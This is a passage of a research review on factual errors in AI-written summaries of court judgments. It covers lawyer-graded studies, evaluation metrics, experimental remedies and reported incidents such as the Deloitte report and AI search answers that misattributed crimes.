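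ROUGE did much better here than in the American study, with ROUGE-1 having an average correlation of 0.664 with the four content grades. The studies used different correlation formulas, so the figures are not directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a real difference. All 48 summaries came from the same model and had similar lengths, so differences in length or style between writers could not affect the ROUGE scores. In a summary of about 40 words, one wrong phrase is also a large part of the text. And one of the four grades was for consistency with the human-written summary, which is close to what ROUGE measures.

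In *CourtPressGER*, Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025) studied the press releases that Germany's highest courts issue about their decisions. For each of 14 cases, three people, including a licensed attorney, ranked the court's own release and ten machine-written versions without knowing who had written them. The court's version had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by GPT-4o's at 4.0. The readers considered all 14 court releases close to publishable, compared with ten of GPT-4o's.

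They also found that 11 of the 14 court releases, and nine of GPT-4o's, contained information that was not in the judgment. The researchers explain that courts regularly add dates, case numbers and social background, so many of these additions are presumably true. The readers did not separate true additions from invented ones, so the counts are not error rates. The counts show that human-written summaries of judgments, like those of legislation, often include outside details.

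### Newer models

The newest model in these gradings by lawyers is DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. In an updated version of *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues, 2024), two lawyers scored 189 headnotes for Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5 each wrote 63 of them.

The two lawyers compared each headnote only with the official one and did not see the decision. This saves time but is a poor way to find wrong details, because a correct date that the official headnote omits looks like an addition the lawyers cannot check.

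A third lawyer read six of the decisions in full and compared them with all three models' headnotes. Claude's occasionally contradicted or oversimplified the decision. Qwen's cited some wrong legal provisions and drew conclusions that the court had not reached. But Qwen also cited the European Convention on Human Rights where the official headnote did not, and the lawyer considered the reference relevant. A grader who had only the official headnote would probably have marked Qwen down for it. DeepSeek R1 came closest to the official headnotes in coverage but often included too much detail.

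*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) gives less direct evidence because it studied legal issues, which are much larger units than names or dates. A model and human annotators listed the issues in court judgments. On 20 judgments that two annotators both worked on, about 93% of the model's issues matched theirs, but the model found only 60% of one annotator's issues and 76% of the other's. Its main fault was omitting issues rather than inventing them.

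A Romanian project has progressed furthest into practical use. *Leveraging Language Models for Document Summarization in the Romanian Judicial System* (Bădoiu, Gutu-Robu and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems built to summarise the documents in a court file, which Romanian judges must do as part of each decision. The first system gave inconsistent dates and confused plaintiffs with defendants. Several courts now use the second, which works in smaller steps that the user can check.

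Bădoiu and colleagues describe the second system's summaries as factually accurate and at human level. Their published evidence is a rise in BERTScore from 0.820 to 0.904 on 100 test cases, their own reading of the summaries, and positive feedback from the courts. They report no error count and no formal grading by lawyers. A summary that swaps plaintiff and defendant could still have a high BERTScore, so readers would need to count the errors to support the claim of accuracy.

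None of these studies has lawyers grading summaries by a leading model of 2026.

### Whether a language model can replace the legal reader

If a model could grade as lawyers do, researchers could test far more summaries, but the results so far look contradictory. In the German study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human rankings at 0.94 (the printed figure is negative because rank 1 is the best). In the Swiss study, DeepSeek V3's scores correlated with the lawyers' at only 0.26, no higher than ROUGE-L's.

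Much of the gap arises because the two studies compared different things. Nagl and colleagues averaged the scores for each of ten systems, which ranged from GPT-4o to a small model whose releases the readers almost never found publishable. Almost any sensible grader would rank these roughly correctly. Rolshoven and colleagues compared scores for individual headnotes, where the differences are smaller and the lawyers' own inconsistencies matter more. A language model may therefore be good enough to choose between systems but not to decide whether a particular summary is safe to use.

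Language models may be particularly weak at grading factual accuracy. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts and a language model graded 50 machine-written appeal judgments. The correlation between the experts' scores and the model's was 0.77 for the verdict and 0.71 for the reasoning, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. These were whole judgments, not summaries, but checking the facts in either requires comparing the text with a source.

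### Errors in summaries written by people

Human-written summaries are not a perfect standard either. Heddaya and colleagues put GPT-4 on a par with the syllabuses and Oyez, so students apparently reported a few errors in the human-written summaries too. The researchers give no examples of these errors, and some may have been the students' own misreadings. Supreme Court justices approve the syllabuses, so they probably contain few real mistakes. In the Dutch study described earlier, the official summaries averaged 4.80 out of 5 for agreement with the judgment.

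In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025), advanced law students rated six one-page summaries of a case file about an insect in a hotel guest's drink. Five came from models from 2024 or earlier, and one came from a lawyer with a year of experience, who had up to six hours to write it. The lawyer's summary received the lowest average rating for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness. Only 27% of the students thought a human had written it, while 61% thought a human had written Claude 3's summary.

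This was one summary of one file by one lawyer, and the file contained the parties' claims, not a judgment. The average also combines accuracy with two other qualities. At least some students did check the facts and noticed that Llama 2 had invented evidence of a complaint on the hotel's website.

### Errors that readers miss

The ten reported errors are probably an undercount, because students could report only the errors they noticed. Heddaya and colleagues expected each evaluation to take 45 minutes. By their averages, an opinion and its five summaries total around 7,000 words or more, so a student had time to read everything once and rank the summaries, but not to look up every name and date.

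Medical research has measured this problem more directly. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that people checking medical texts for factual errors missed major and minor errors on a first pass that other reviewers later confirmed. Adding a language model's suggestions uncovered more errors, but the model also missed some that people had found.

Two independent readers make it possible to estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 4 errors in a set of summaries, the other finds 6, and 2 of these are the same. The second reader has caught 2 of the first reader's 4, or half. If that reader catches half of all errors, the 6 found imply a total of about 12:

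$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{4 \times 6}{2} = 12$$

Together the readers have found 8 mistakes, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both readers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. Heddaya and colleagues had more than one reader for some opinions but do not report how often two students flagged the same error.

The samples are also too small to measure rare errors. If ten of 57 readings found an error in a Mistral summary, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 29%, even if one treats all the readings as independent. If perfect readers had checked one model's summaries of all 33 opinions and found no errors, the true share of faulty summaries could still be as high as 9%.

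Comparing two good models takes far more reading. Researchers would need roughly 590 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one with errors in 5% of its summaries from one with errors in 2%. If one student read both models' summaries and spent 45 minutes on each opinion, this would take about 440 hours.

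## Experiments in preventing and correcting wrong names and numbers

Some researchers have tried to stop models from writing wrong details, and others have tried to correct the summaries afterwards. They mostly judge success by the automatic scores described earlier, which can rise without the summary becoming more accurate. How each remedy works therefore matters too. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may respond differently.

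### Further training on judgments

Deroy and colleagues trained Legal-LED and Legal-Pegasus further on judgments paired with human-written summaries. They had 7,030 pairs for India but only 693 for the UK. The table shows the scores before and after this training.

| Model and test set | NEPrec | NumPrec | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-LED, India | 0.719 → 0.827 | 0.819 → 0.976 | 0.108 → 0.255 |
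| Legal-Pegasus, India | 0.842 → 0.854 | 0.948 → 0.995 | 0.133 → 0.251 |
| Legal-LED, UK | 0.874 → 0.882 | 0.914 → 0.989 | 0.107 → 0.159 |
| Legal-Pegasus, UK | 0.907 → 0.907 | 0.959 → 0.992 | 0.101 → 0.178 |

On Indian judgments, the share of Legal-LED's numbers that did not match fell from 18.1% to 2.4%, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 2.2%.

Names improved much less. The only big gain was for Legal-LED on Indian judgments, where it stopped inventing American courts after the training. Even then, 17.3% of its names did not match. Some of these may not have been wrong names, because the retrained models still ran some words and sentences together, and a name joined to the next word could count as unmatched.

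ROUGE-2 rose too, so the models do not seem to have avoided errors by leaving things out. After the training, Legal-Pegasus's summaries of Indian judgments contained 24.3% of the headnotes' word pairs, up from 12.0%.

Datta and colleagues first trained the model T5 to fill short gaps in about 27,000 Indian judgments and statutes, with around 15% of the text hidden. They then trained this version and an ordinary T5 on the same 2,185 judgments with summaries. The gap-filling stage raised NEPrec from 65.3 to 83.8 out of 100, which roughly halved the share of unmatched names.

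Training on the same legal texts barely improved the names in Gemma 2's summaries. NEPrec rose from 47.0 to 48.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemma was trained to predict the next token instead of filling gaps, and the texts were split into shorter pieces, but the researchers did not test whether either difference mattered. Their expert's average score for how well Gemma's summaries covered important information rose from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5 after the extra training, but this was based on only ten judgments.

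T5 may have improved partly by copying more. About 90% of the words in this collection's English summaries are in passages taken from the judgments, and a model that learns to copy long passages will get most names right. T5's SummaC score, which is higher when wording is copied, rose from 67.9 to 81.8 with the extra stage. The benefit could therefore be smaller for summaries written entirely in new words.

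### Giving the model a list of names

Expert summaries of legislation often mention laws that are not in the source document. Bendahman and colleagues tried to teach a model to add the correct laws. Their program linked each document in a collection to its subject, to similar documents and to the names and laws it contained. For each document to be summarised, the program followed up to three links, collected the names and laws it reached, and put 20 of them in front of the text as suggestions.

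Most of the suggestions were poor. For European Union acts, only 21% of the laws the program collected matched the expert's additions, and the program found only 36% of those additions.

The suggestions still helped a little. The table gives results for a model that received suggestions of this quality both during and after training.

| Share of names and laws in the model's summaries | EU acts | French texts |
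|---|---|---|
| Also in the source document (higher is better) | 24% → 35% | 12% → 36% |
| Missing from the expert's summary (lower is better) | 73% → 68% | 94% → 81% |

The first row is the same measure as NEPrec, and the summaries still scored very poorly on it. In the second row, an existing method that trains the model to cover more of the source's names did nearly as well, with 70% and 82%. The "2017/1939" error mentioned earlier also came from a guided model.

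One version did worse on the EU acts than having no suggestions. Bendahman and colleagues trained it with only the expert's real additions in the list, then gave it the program's mixed suggestions when it wrote the summaries. The share missing from the expert's summary rose from 73% to 78%, probably because the model had learned to rely on everything in the list.

In a University of Edinburgh master's thesis, *Faithfulness and Content Selection in Long-Input Multi-Document Summarisation*, Sebire (2023) trained the model PEGASUS to write its own list of the names it would mention, in order, before writing the summary. Earlier research outside law had reported that this technique, called entity chaining, reduced invented names. In summaries of American civil rights lawsuits, it had little effect on the errors that remained.

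This failure is unsurprising because the model that makes mistakes in the summary also writes the list, and nothing in the technique checks the list against the source. If a wrong name gets into the list, the model is likely to repeat it in the summary.

Sebire had more success choosing which passages the model read. The files for each lawsuit averaged about 99,000 words, far more than PEGASUS could process. When Sebire used the reference summary to pick the best passages, the ROUGE-1 score was 5.56 points above the previous best result for any model. This method can't be used in practice, because a new case has no reference summary. When a program picked the passages, the full system beat PEGASUS's earlier score by only 0.99 points.

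### Telling the model not to hallucinate

Deroy and colleagues considered the large general-purpose models too expensive to retrain, so they added two sentences to the prompt instead. They asked the models for complete sentences and told them, "Do not have hallucinations and inconsistencies in your summary."

| Model and test set | NEPrec | NumPrec | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, short pieces, India | 0.901 → 0.917 | 0.956 → 0.979 | 0.186 → 0.128 |
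| Davinci, India | 0.895 → 0.922 | 0.932 → 0.964 | 0.195 → 0.151 |
| ChatGPT, long pieces, India | 0.944 → 0.955 | 0.975 → 0.989 | 0.149 → 0.118 |
| ChatGPT, short pieces, UK | 0.900 → 0.947 | 0.952 → 0.981 | 0.163 → 0.140 |
| Davinci, UK | 0.926 → 0.932 | 0.977 → 0.984 | 0.187 → 0.131 |
| ChatGPT, long pieces, UK | 0.956 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.988 | 0.148 → 0.135 |

More names and numbers matched in every row, but ROUGE-2 always fell.

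The first row may overstate the effect on numbers. The only new ChatGPT prompt the researchers print also changes the basic request to ask for "at most" a certain number of words. With that wording and no warning about hallucinations, ChatGPT already had a NumPrec of 0.974 on the Indian judgments. If the researchers used the printed prompt on those judgments, the two added sentences raised NumPrec by only 0.005 but raised NEPrec from 0.886 to 0.917, a larger gain than the table shows.

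It is also unclear which of the two sentences helped. ChatGPT sometimes stopped in the middle of a name, and the partial name may count as unmatched. Asking for complete sentences could raise the scores without reducing factual errors.

The lower ROUGE-2 scores partly reflect missing detail. Deroy and colleagues read several of the new summaries and found less key information, including fewer names. ChatGPT's average fell from 16.5 names per summary to 13.9. Multiplying these averages by NEPrec gives a rough idea of what was lost.

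| ChatGPT, short pieces, India | Plain request | With the two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Names per summary | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Names that match the judgment | 14.9 | 12.7 |
| Names that do not match | 1.6 | 1.2 |

On average, each summary lost about two matched names and about half an unmatched one, or roughly four matched names for every unmatched name avoided. More than half of the improvement came from writing fewer names. At the old unmatched rate of 9.9%, a summary with 13.9 names would have had 1.4 unmatched names, down from 1.6.

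The researchers do not report which names disappeared, so it is unclear whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The fall in ROUGE-2 suggests that at least some of the lost material was in the headnotes, where an editor had thought it worth including.

Missing detail cannot explain the whole fall for Indian judgments. If ChatGPT had only left things out at random, the share of its word pairs that also occur in the headnote should have stayed about the same, but it dropped from 0.199 to 0.151. For the UK judgments, the corresponding share rose slightly, from 0.164 to 0.169, while coverage of the press summary fell from 0.163 to 0.125. That is closer to what one would expect from a summary that is only less detailed.

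Anyone testing a similar instruction should therefore also count how many items from a short list of required details, such as the parties, the outcome, the sums and any deadline, remain in the summaries. This would show whether a better score came from greater accuracy or from leaving details out.

### Replacing names and numbers that do not match

Deroy and colleagues' third remedy edits the finished summary. It works in five steps:

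1. spaCy lists every name and number in the judgment and every name and number in the summary.
2. The program picks out those in the summary that are not in the judgment.
3. BERT, a language model, converts each of these, and each name and number in the judgment, into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and similar texts tend to have similar embeddings.
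4. The program measures how similar each unmatched item is to every item in the judgment.
5. It replaces each unmatched item with the most similar one from the judgment. It may replace a number only with another number.

In symbols, let $V$ be the set of names and numbers in the judgment and $e(s)$ the embedding of an unmatched item $s$. The program replaces $s$ with

$$\arg\max_{v \in V} \frac{e(s) \cdot e(v)}{\lVert e(s) \rVert \, \lVert e(v) \rVert}$$

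The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The table shows the results for Indian judgments.

| Model | NEPrec | NumPrec | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, short pieces | 0.901 → 0.929 | 0.956 → 0.984 | 0.186 → 0.192 |
| Davinci | 0.895 → 0.932 | 0.932 → 0.972 | 0.195 → 0.198 |
| ChatGPT, long pieces | 0.944 → 0.958 | 0.975 → 0.993 | 0.149 → 0.155 |

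On UK judgments, NEPrec rose by 0.011 to 0.057, and ROUGE-2 again rose slightly. The method replaces details, whereas the added instructions encouraged the model to leave them out. Deroy and colleagues call the method "quite effective".

However, the gains in NEPrec and NumPrec are not good evidence of accuracy. The method inserts only names and numbers from the judgment, so it would raise both scores even if every replacement were wrong.

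Both scores should reach 1, because no unmatched items should remain. The researchers do not explain why they stay lower. spaCy may recognise names differently in the edited sentences, or it may split an inserted name such as "Aiyar, N. Chandrasekhara" at the comma.

The small rise in ROUGE-2 is more independent evidence, since the program does not use the headnote. But almost any name from the judgment is more likely than an invented one to be in the headnote, so even poorly chosen replacements could raise this score.

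The invented case of Mr Okafor and Mrs Marsh shows what can go wrong. The replacements in this table are hypothetical and did not come from a real program.

| Before | After | Effect | NEPrec |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pay Mrs Marshall" | "pay Mrs Marsh" | Corrects the error | 0.67 → 1 |
| "pay Mrs Marshall" | "pay Mrs Nair" | Turns an unsupported detail into a misplaced one | 0.67 → 1 |
| "Lowestoft, Suffolk" | "Lowestoft, Norwich" | Turns a true addition into an error | 0.75 → 1 |

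The second replacement makes the summary worse because the error is now harder to find. A search of the judgment would expose "Marshall" at once, but a search for "Nair" finds Mr Okafor's barrister, so the reader has to work out her role to notice the mistake.

The program also leaves misplaced details alone, because they appear in the judgment. A correctly calculated "10%" deposit does not appear there, so the program would replace it with another number.

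### Two published corrections

Deroy and colleagues print two examples of corrected sentences. Both come from summaries of *W.H. King vs Republic Of India And Another* (1952), the Indian Supreme Court case mentioned earlier, in which King, a tenant, had allegedly demanded money for vacant possession of a flat. N. Chandrasekhara Aiyar gave the judgment.

In the first example, Davinci wrote that King had asked for Rs 30,000 and later reduced this to Rs 26,500. The program correctly changed the second sum to Rs 29,500. The judgment gives the prosecution's case as a demand for Rs 30,000, "later on reduced to Rs. 29,500".

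The program could easily have picked another sum, because the judgment also mentions Rs 30,500 that the police recovered from King's car, Rs 2,000 for the furniture and Rs 1,000 still owing on it. Any of these would have given the same NumPrec. The online text also has the law report's page numbers, 419 to 425, scattered through it, and a program that does not remove them could insert one as a sum of money.

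In the second example, the summary stated that "the Honorable Chandrasekhar A. Lama" had entered a final judgment on February 1, 2020. The program replaced the name with "Aiyar, N. Chandrasekhara", the correct judge. But it left the date unchanged, although the court decided the case on 1 February 1952. The number 2020 does not occur in the judgment, so the program should have replaced it under the method's rule. The researchers do not comment on this.

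The sentence may contain a more serious error. In the nearly identical sentence that Deroy and colleagues attribute to Legal-LED, the final judgment is "against W.H. King". King actually won, as the Supreme Court set aside his conviction and ordered the refund of a Rs 30,000 fine if he had already paid it. The printed correction stops before the outcome, but if the summary continued in the same way, the program corrected the judge's name in a sentence that named the wrong winner.

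One of the two corrections presented as examples therefore still contains a false date. Deroy and colleagues do not report how many replacements were correct across all the summaries, though they accept that the method cannot correct every error. The program would be safer if it highlighted each unmatched name, as LawNet does, and suggested the closest match, so that a person could check the judgment and decide.

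### Choosing between drafts

A system can write several summaries and keep the best instead of correcting one. *Improving abstractive summarization of legal rulings through textual entailment* (Feijo and Moreira, 2023) proposes LegalSumm, which makes different selections of text from a ruling and uses separately trained models to write a summary from each. An entailment model then estimates how well the source supports each summary, and the system keeps the one with the best score.

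Feijo and Moreira report that the chosen drafts scored better on every version of ROUGE they used. A wrong name hardly changes a ROUGE score, so this does not show that the chosen drafts had fewer wrong names.

Sebire questions how the entailment model learned to recognise a faithful summary. Its examples of unfaithful summaries were summaries of different cases, which have the wrong parties and usually the wrong subject, so a model can learn to reject them without learning to detect one wrong date. Sebire also points out that the chosen draft comes from only one part of the ruling and probably omits important material from the rest, so here too an attempt to reduce errors may lose detail.

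Choosing between drafts can work only if at least one of them is right. By the rough estimate given earlier, all 16 names in a GPT-4 Turbo summary of an Indian judgment would match about 38% of the time. With three independent drafts, the chance that at least one has no unmatched names is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.38)^3 \approx 0.76$$

This is the best case, because it assumes that the checker always recognises the right draft and that the drafts do not share errors. If a list of barristers beside the parties' names causes an error in one draft, it may well cause the same error in the other two.

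### Checking the form of a summary

The newest of these experiments, from the French student conference RECITAL in 2026, controls the form of the summary. In *De la génération libre à la génération contrôlée*, Baccari had Mistral 7B summarise 100 US Supreme Court cases in pieces and then combine the results. In one version, software called PydanticAI required separate fields for the facts, the legal question and the conclusion. It rejected any output that did not fit this form, and the model tried again.

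Baccari also tried adding related passages from other cases, and revising a first summary with passages from the same case.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.852 |
| Passages from other cases added | 0.287 | 0.135 | 0.818 |
| First summary revised with passages from the same case | 0.338 | 0.200 | 0.852 |
| Required fields and repeated validation | 0.438 | 0.234 | 0.858 |

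Baccari concludes that validation improves factual alignment as well as form, but these scores measure only similarity to the reference summary. The reference summaries have the same three sections, so a summary that uses them should score higher even if it is no more accurate. The validation does not compare names or numbers with the judgment, so a conclusion with the wrong date would pass.

The input also included the Court's syllabus, an official summary that the model could draw on. It would not have that help with a judgment that nobody has summarised.

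Adding passages from other cases made every score worse. Baccari suggests that the outside documents disturbed the reasoning. They also bring in other people's names, dates and sums, which the model could attach to the wrong case. Bendahman and colleagues' method would carry the same risk if somebody used it to suggest names from similar judgments.

A form could catch more errors if each field for a party, date or sum also required a supporting quotation from the judgment. The software could then reject any entry whose quotation did not appear in the judgment. A person or another model would still need to decide whether the quotation supported the entry.

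### Copying the supporting passages

*Automatic Summarization of Legal Texts, Extractive Summarization using LLMs* (Preti, Giannone and colleagues, 2024) describes work on Italian *massime*, which are short statements of the legal principle in a decision. GPT-3.5 first drafts a summary. A program then replaces the entire draft with the passages of the judgment whose words overlap most with it.

This raised ROUGE-2 from 0.13 to 0.20 with a prompt written specially for *massime*, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 with a general prompt. A system trained to select sentences scored 0.30. The test had only 61 examples, and Preti and colleagues warn that chance affects the scores considerably.

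They write that their method removes any possibility of hallucination. Copying rules out invented words, but an example they print shows how badly a copied summary can mislead. A security firm had sued INPS, Italy's social security institute, for a higher fee. One copied summary includes the trial court's order that INPS pay 1,148,787,862 lire, followed by the firm's appeal to the Court of Cassation. It omits that the appeal court had rejected the firm's claim and that the Court of Cassation dismissed the firm's final appeal, so a reader would think that INPS had lost.

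GPT-3.5's draft had included both of those results. They disappeared when the program replaced the draft with copied passages.

The other copied summary is missing several article numbers. It refers at one point to the strict interpretation of "art. civ.", with no number, and it ends at "ex art." The program seems to have treated the full stop in "art.", short for "article", as the end of a sentence.

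A safer design would keep the model's sentence and show the copied passage beside it. The reader would then have a readable summary and could compare each name or number with the original wording.

### Linking sentences to paragraphs

Links to numbered paragraphs serve the same purpose and take up less space. The UK Supreme Court's press summaries already have them. In the invented case, a linked summary might read: "The court dismissed Mr Okafor's appeal [4] against an order to pay Mrs Marsh £42,000 [3] for refusing to complete a contract of 2 June 2016 [2]." A reader who opens paragraph 3 to check the £42,000 will also see that the sum falls to £23,500 if Mr Okafor returns the deposit, which the summary omits.

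Links could also improve automatic checks, because a program could look for each name and number in the linked paragraph instead of the whole judgment. If the summary dated the contract to 14 March 2019 and linked the date to paragraph 2, the program would flag the date, because it appears only in paragraph 1. If the model linked it to paragraph 1 instead, the program would accept it, but a reader who followed the link would see that the date is that of a court order and that the paragraph doesn't mention a contract.

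This would not catch everything. A cited paragraph can contain two dates, and the summary may give the wrong one. Links also don't help readers find an important condition in a paragraph that the summary never cites. A fairly simple trial could measure the benefit for readers by planting wrong details in a set of summaries, giving only half of the readers the links, and comparing how many errors each group finds.

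### Filling in details from court records

Some details can be filled in without a language model. The published report of King's case begins with labelled fields for the petitioner, the respondent, the judges and the date of judgment. A program that copied the date from its field would have written 1 February 1952 instead of the model's 2020.

Records can be wrong or incomplete too. On the web page for King's case, the website's own list of judges names four, while the law report's list below it has a fifth, Sudhi Ranjan Das. A program that used the website's list would leave him out.

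Fields like these also cover only the details that identify a case. They omit the demand for Rs 29,500, the date of the police operation and the refund of the fine, so the model would still have to find those in the text and match them to the right events.

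## Reported cases of AI misstating real court proceedings

Outside of tests, AI systems have also given people wrong accounts of court cases. One mistake led to the cancellation of a concert, and another put the names of people outside the case into a federal court order.

The systems in these incidents worked from court files, press releases, news articles, a short summary or just a web link. None is known to have summarised a judgment from its full text, so the incidents are weak evidence of how a model performs when it has that text. Several incidents also come from undecided lawsuits, and the facts reported for those are one side's allegations.

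### An Australian report on welfare penalties

The incident closest to ordinary summarising happened in Australia. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, summarised a case that Deanna Amato had brought over "robo-debt", a scheme in which the government calculated welfare debts automatically. A judge had made consent orders (orders agreed by the parties) in that case in November 2019.

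The department, DEWR (2025), later released an email to Deloitte that lists the errors a journalist had reported.

| Deloitte's report | The court's records |
|---|---|
| The judge is "Justice Davis" | The judge was Justice Davies |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 | The orders have no such paragraphs and do not contain the quotation |
| Another quotation from paragraph 30 | It comes from paragraph 9 |
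| A case citation from 2021, in three places | The citation belongs to an unrelated migration case |

A careful reader could have noticed that a 2021 citation cannot belong to orders made in 2019. The false quotation, that officials must have evidence that a debt is owed, is harder to spot because a judge in such a case could easily have written it.

In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used AI tools at the end of the review to shorten a prepared summary of Amato's case and to complete and format the footnotes. The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system that ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

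According to Deloitte, the shorter version was made from somebody's summary, not from the court's orders. The model could only have guessed at any paragraph number missing from that summary. But the false quotation may already have been in the summary, or have come from the work on the footnotes. Deloitte confirmed that AI had produced wrong footnotes and that a further review had found other inaccurate outputs, but it did not identify in its letter which step introduced the quotation.

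Accounts of the cause also differ. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said that Deloitte's internal review linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about AI. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause, although its letter to the finance department implied that it had.

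People had checked the report before its release. Three days before the date on the report, the department sent Deloitte a list of twelve initial formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Deloitte wrote in its letter that staff had reviewed the AI output as company policy required, and had corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

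The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the total (Rishniw, 2025). Deloitte agreed and supplied a corrected report, but it stood by its findings and recommendations. Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who exposed the errors, considered the false quotation worse than the report's invented academic references. He told 1News that the quotation misstated the law to a government that relied on the report (*Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report*, 2025). The corrected version also needed corrections, and the department replaced it in February 2026.

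### A federal court order with the wrong parties

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Grassley (2025), a US senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed mistakes in the order in a letter to the judge. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law, and referred to sworn statements by four people who appear nowhere in the case. According to Mississippi Today's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025), it also cited a non-existent case.

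Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order by combining public information from the docket, the court's file on the case. That file contained the right names. It is unclear from the letter whether the clerk gave Perplexity the documents or left it to search for them. The errors would be a serious failure to follow a text if Perplexity was given the documents, but closer to answering from memory if it had to search for them.

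The state's lawyers raised the errors two days after the order, and Wingate replaced it the next day. On 1 August he called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them further. In his October letter, he wrote that an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review.

A second law clerk now checks every draft in Wingate's chambers, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft. The printouts should expose an invented case, but the second clerk would also have to compare the draft with the court file, which has the correct names, to catch a misnamed plaintiff.

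Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in the same month. Neals (2025) reports that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers. Grassley cites a news headline that describes the errors as made-up quotes. The incident seems closer to invented citations than to a wrong account of the case before the court.

According to both letters, the commercial software that the judges' clerks use to check citations contains AI, and the clerks are expected to verify its work.

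### One lawsuit, with and without its text

An incident from May 2023 allows a rough comparison of how ChatGPT performs with and without the text of a court document. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked it to summarise a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. According to the later court decision, which the American think tank AEI quotes, Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it only a link to the complaint.

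This time ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. The actual defendant was the attorney general of Washington state. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew this version of ChatGPT had no information from after the lawsuit was filed, and that he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

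Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. Riehl had not believed the summary, and Walters conceded that it had caused him no actual damage.

This was one conversation with an old model, and Riehl did not set it up as an experiment. Still, the user and lawsuit were the same throughout, and the serious error appeared only when the model lacked the text. Current chatbots can usually open a link, but some court documents are behind a login or a paywall. A model that answers without being able to open the document could make the same kind of error.

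### People who received somebody else's crime

ChatGPT's summary of the Indian contempt case wrongly described four lawyers as convicted appellants. In some published incidents, AI has similarly presented a person connected with a case as the accused.

Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. In *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, heise online explains that these were defendants in trials he had covered. Copilot probably confused him with them because his name would have appeared with every article, close to descriptions of the crimes.

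Hoodline, a local news site that uses AI, made a similar mistake about a murder case in California. It reported that the district attorney of San Mateo County, the county's chief prosecutor, had been charged with the murder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 825* attributes the error to a misreading of a press release about a case the district attorney's office was prosecuting. A sentence quoted in Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* puts the prosecutor's title directly before the accused man's name, which attaches a real title to the wrong person. Google News had recommended the story to the Techdirt writer.

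Two other people have sued Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with its search results. One is Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler. According to the website of CKOM, a Canadian radio station, he claims that an Overview described him as convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online. MacIsaac has said the information came from articles about another man with the same surname.

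In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, confronted MacIsaac with the Overview and cancelled one of his concerts. It later apologised publicly. MacIsaac is suing Google for C$1.5 million, and no court has tested his allegations. If his account is right, this is a clear example of someone acting on false AI output about criminal convictions.

The other claimant is James Keene, an American author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his latest complaint alleges that in May 2025 an Overview described him as serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not contain this. Keene says he told Google about the error and received a private apology. The complaint alleges that in June 2026 an Overview again described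 him as serving a life sentence, this time in a North Carolina prison.

In September 2026, a judge allowed part of the case to proceed, but Keene has yet to prove his allegations. If they are true, this kind of error was still reaching the public in mid-2026, more than a year after the first complaint.

Keene's complaint would also be hard to summarise accurately. Keene claims at least $2,500,000 on the first page but asks for "$250.000.000" in a later paragraph, with full stops instead of the usual American commas. If the full stops are read as commas, the second figure is a hundred times the first. A faithful summary would have to mention both figures, since the complaint does not explain the difference.

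### A solar company and a lawsuit against its competitors

The Minnesota attorney general sued several solar companies and lenders in 2022. According to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the company's complaint against Google, an AI Overview wrongly stated that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, a Minnesota solar installer. The attorney general had never sued the company.

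The Overview cited four web pages in support. Wolf River's complaint goes through them one by one.

| Page cited by the Overview | What the complaint says about it |
|---|---|
| A newspaper article about hidden fees for solar panels | It does not report a lawsuit against Wolf River |
| A customer review | It does not mention the attorney general's lawsuit |
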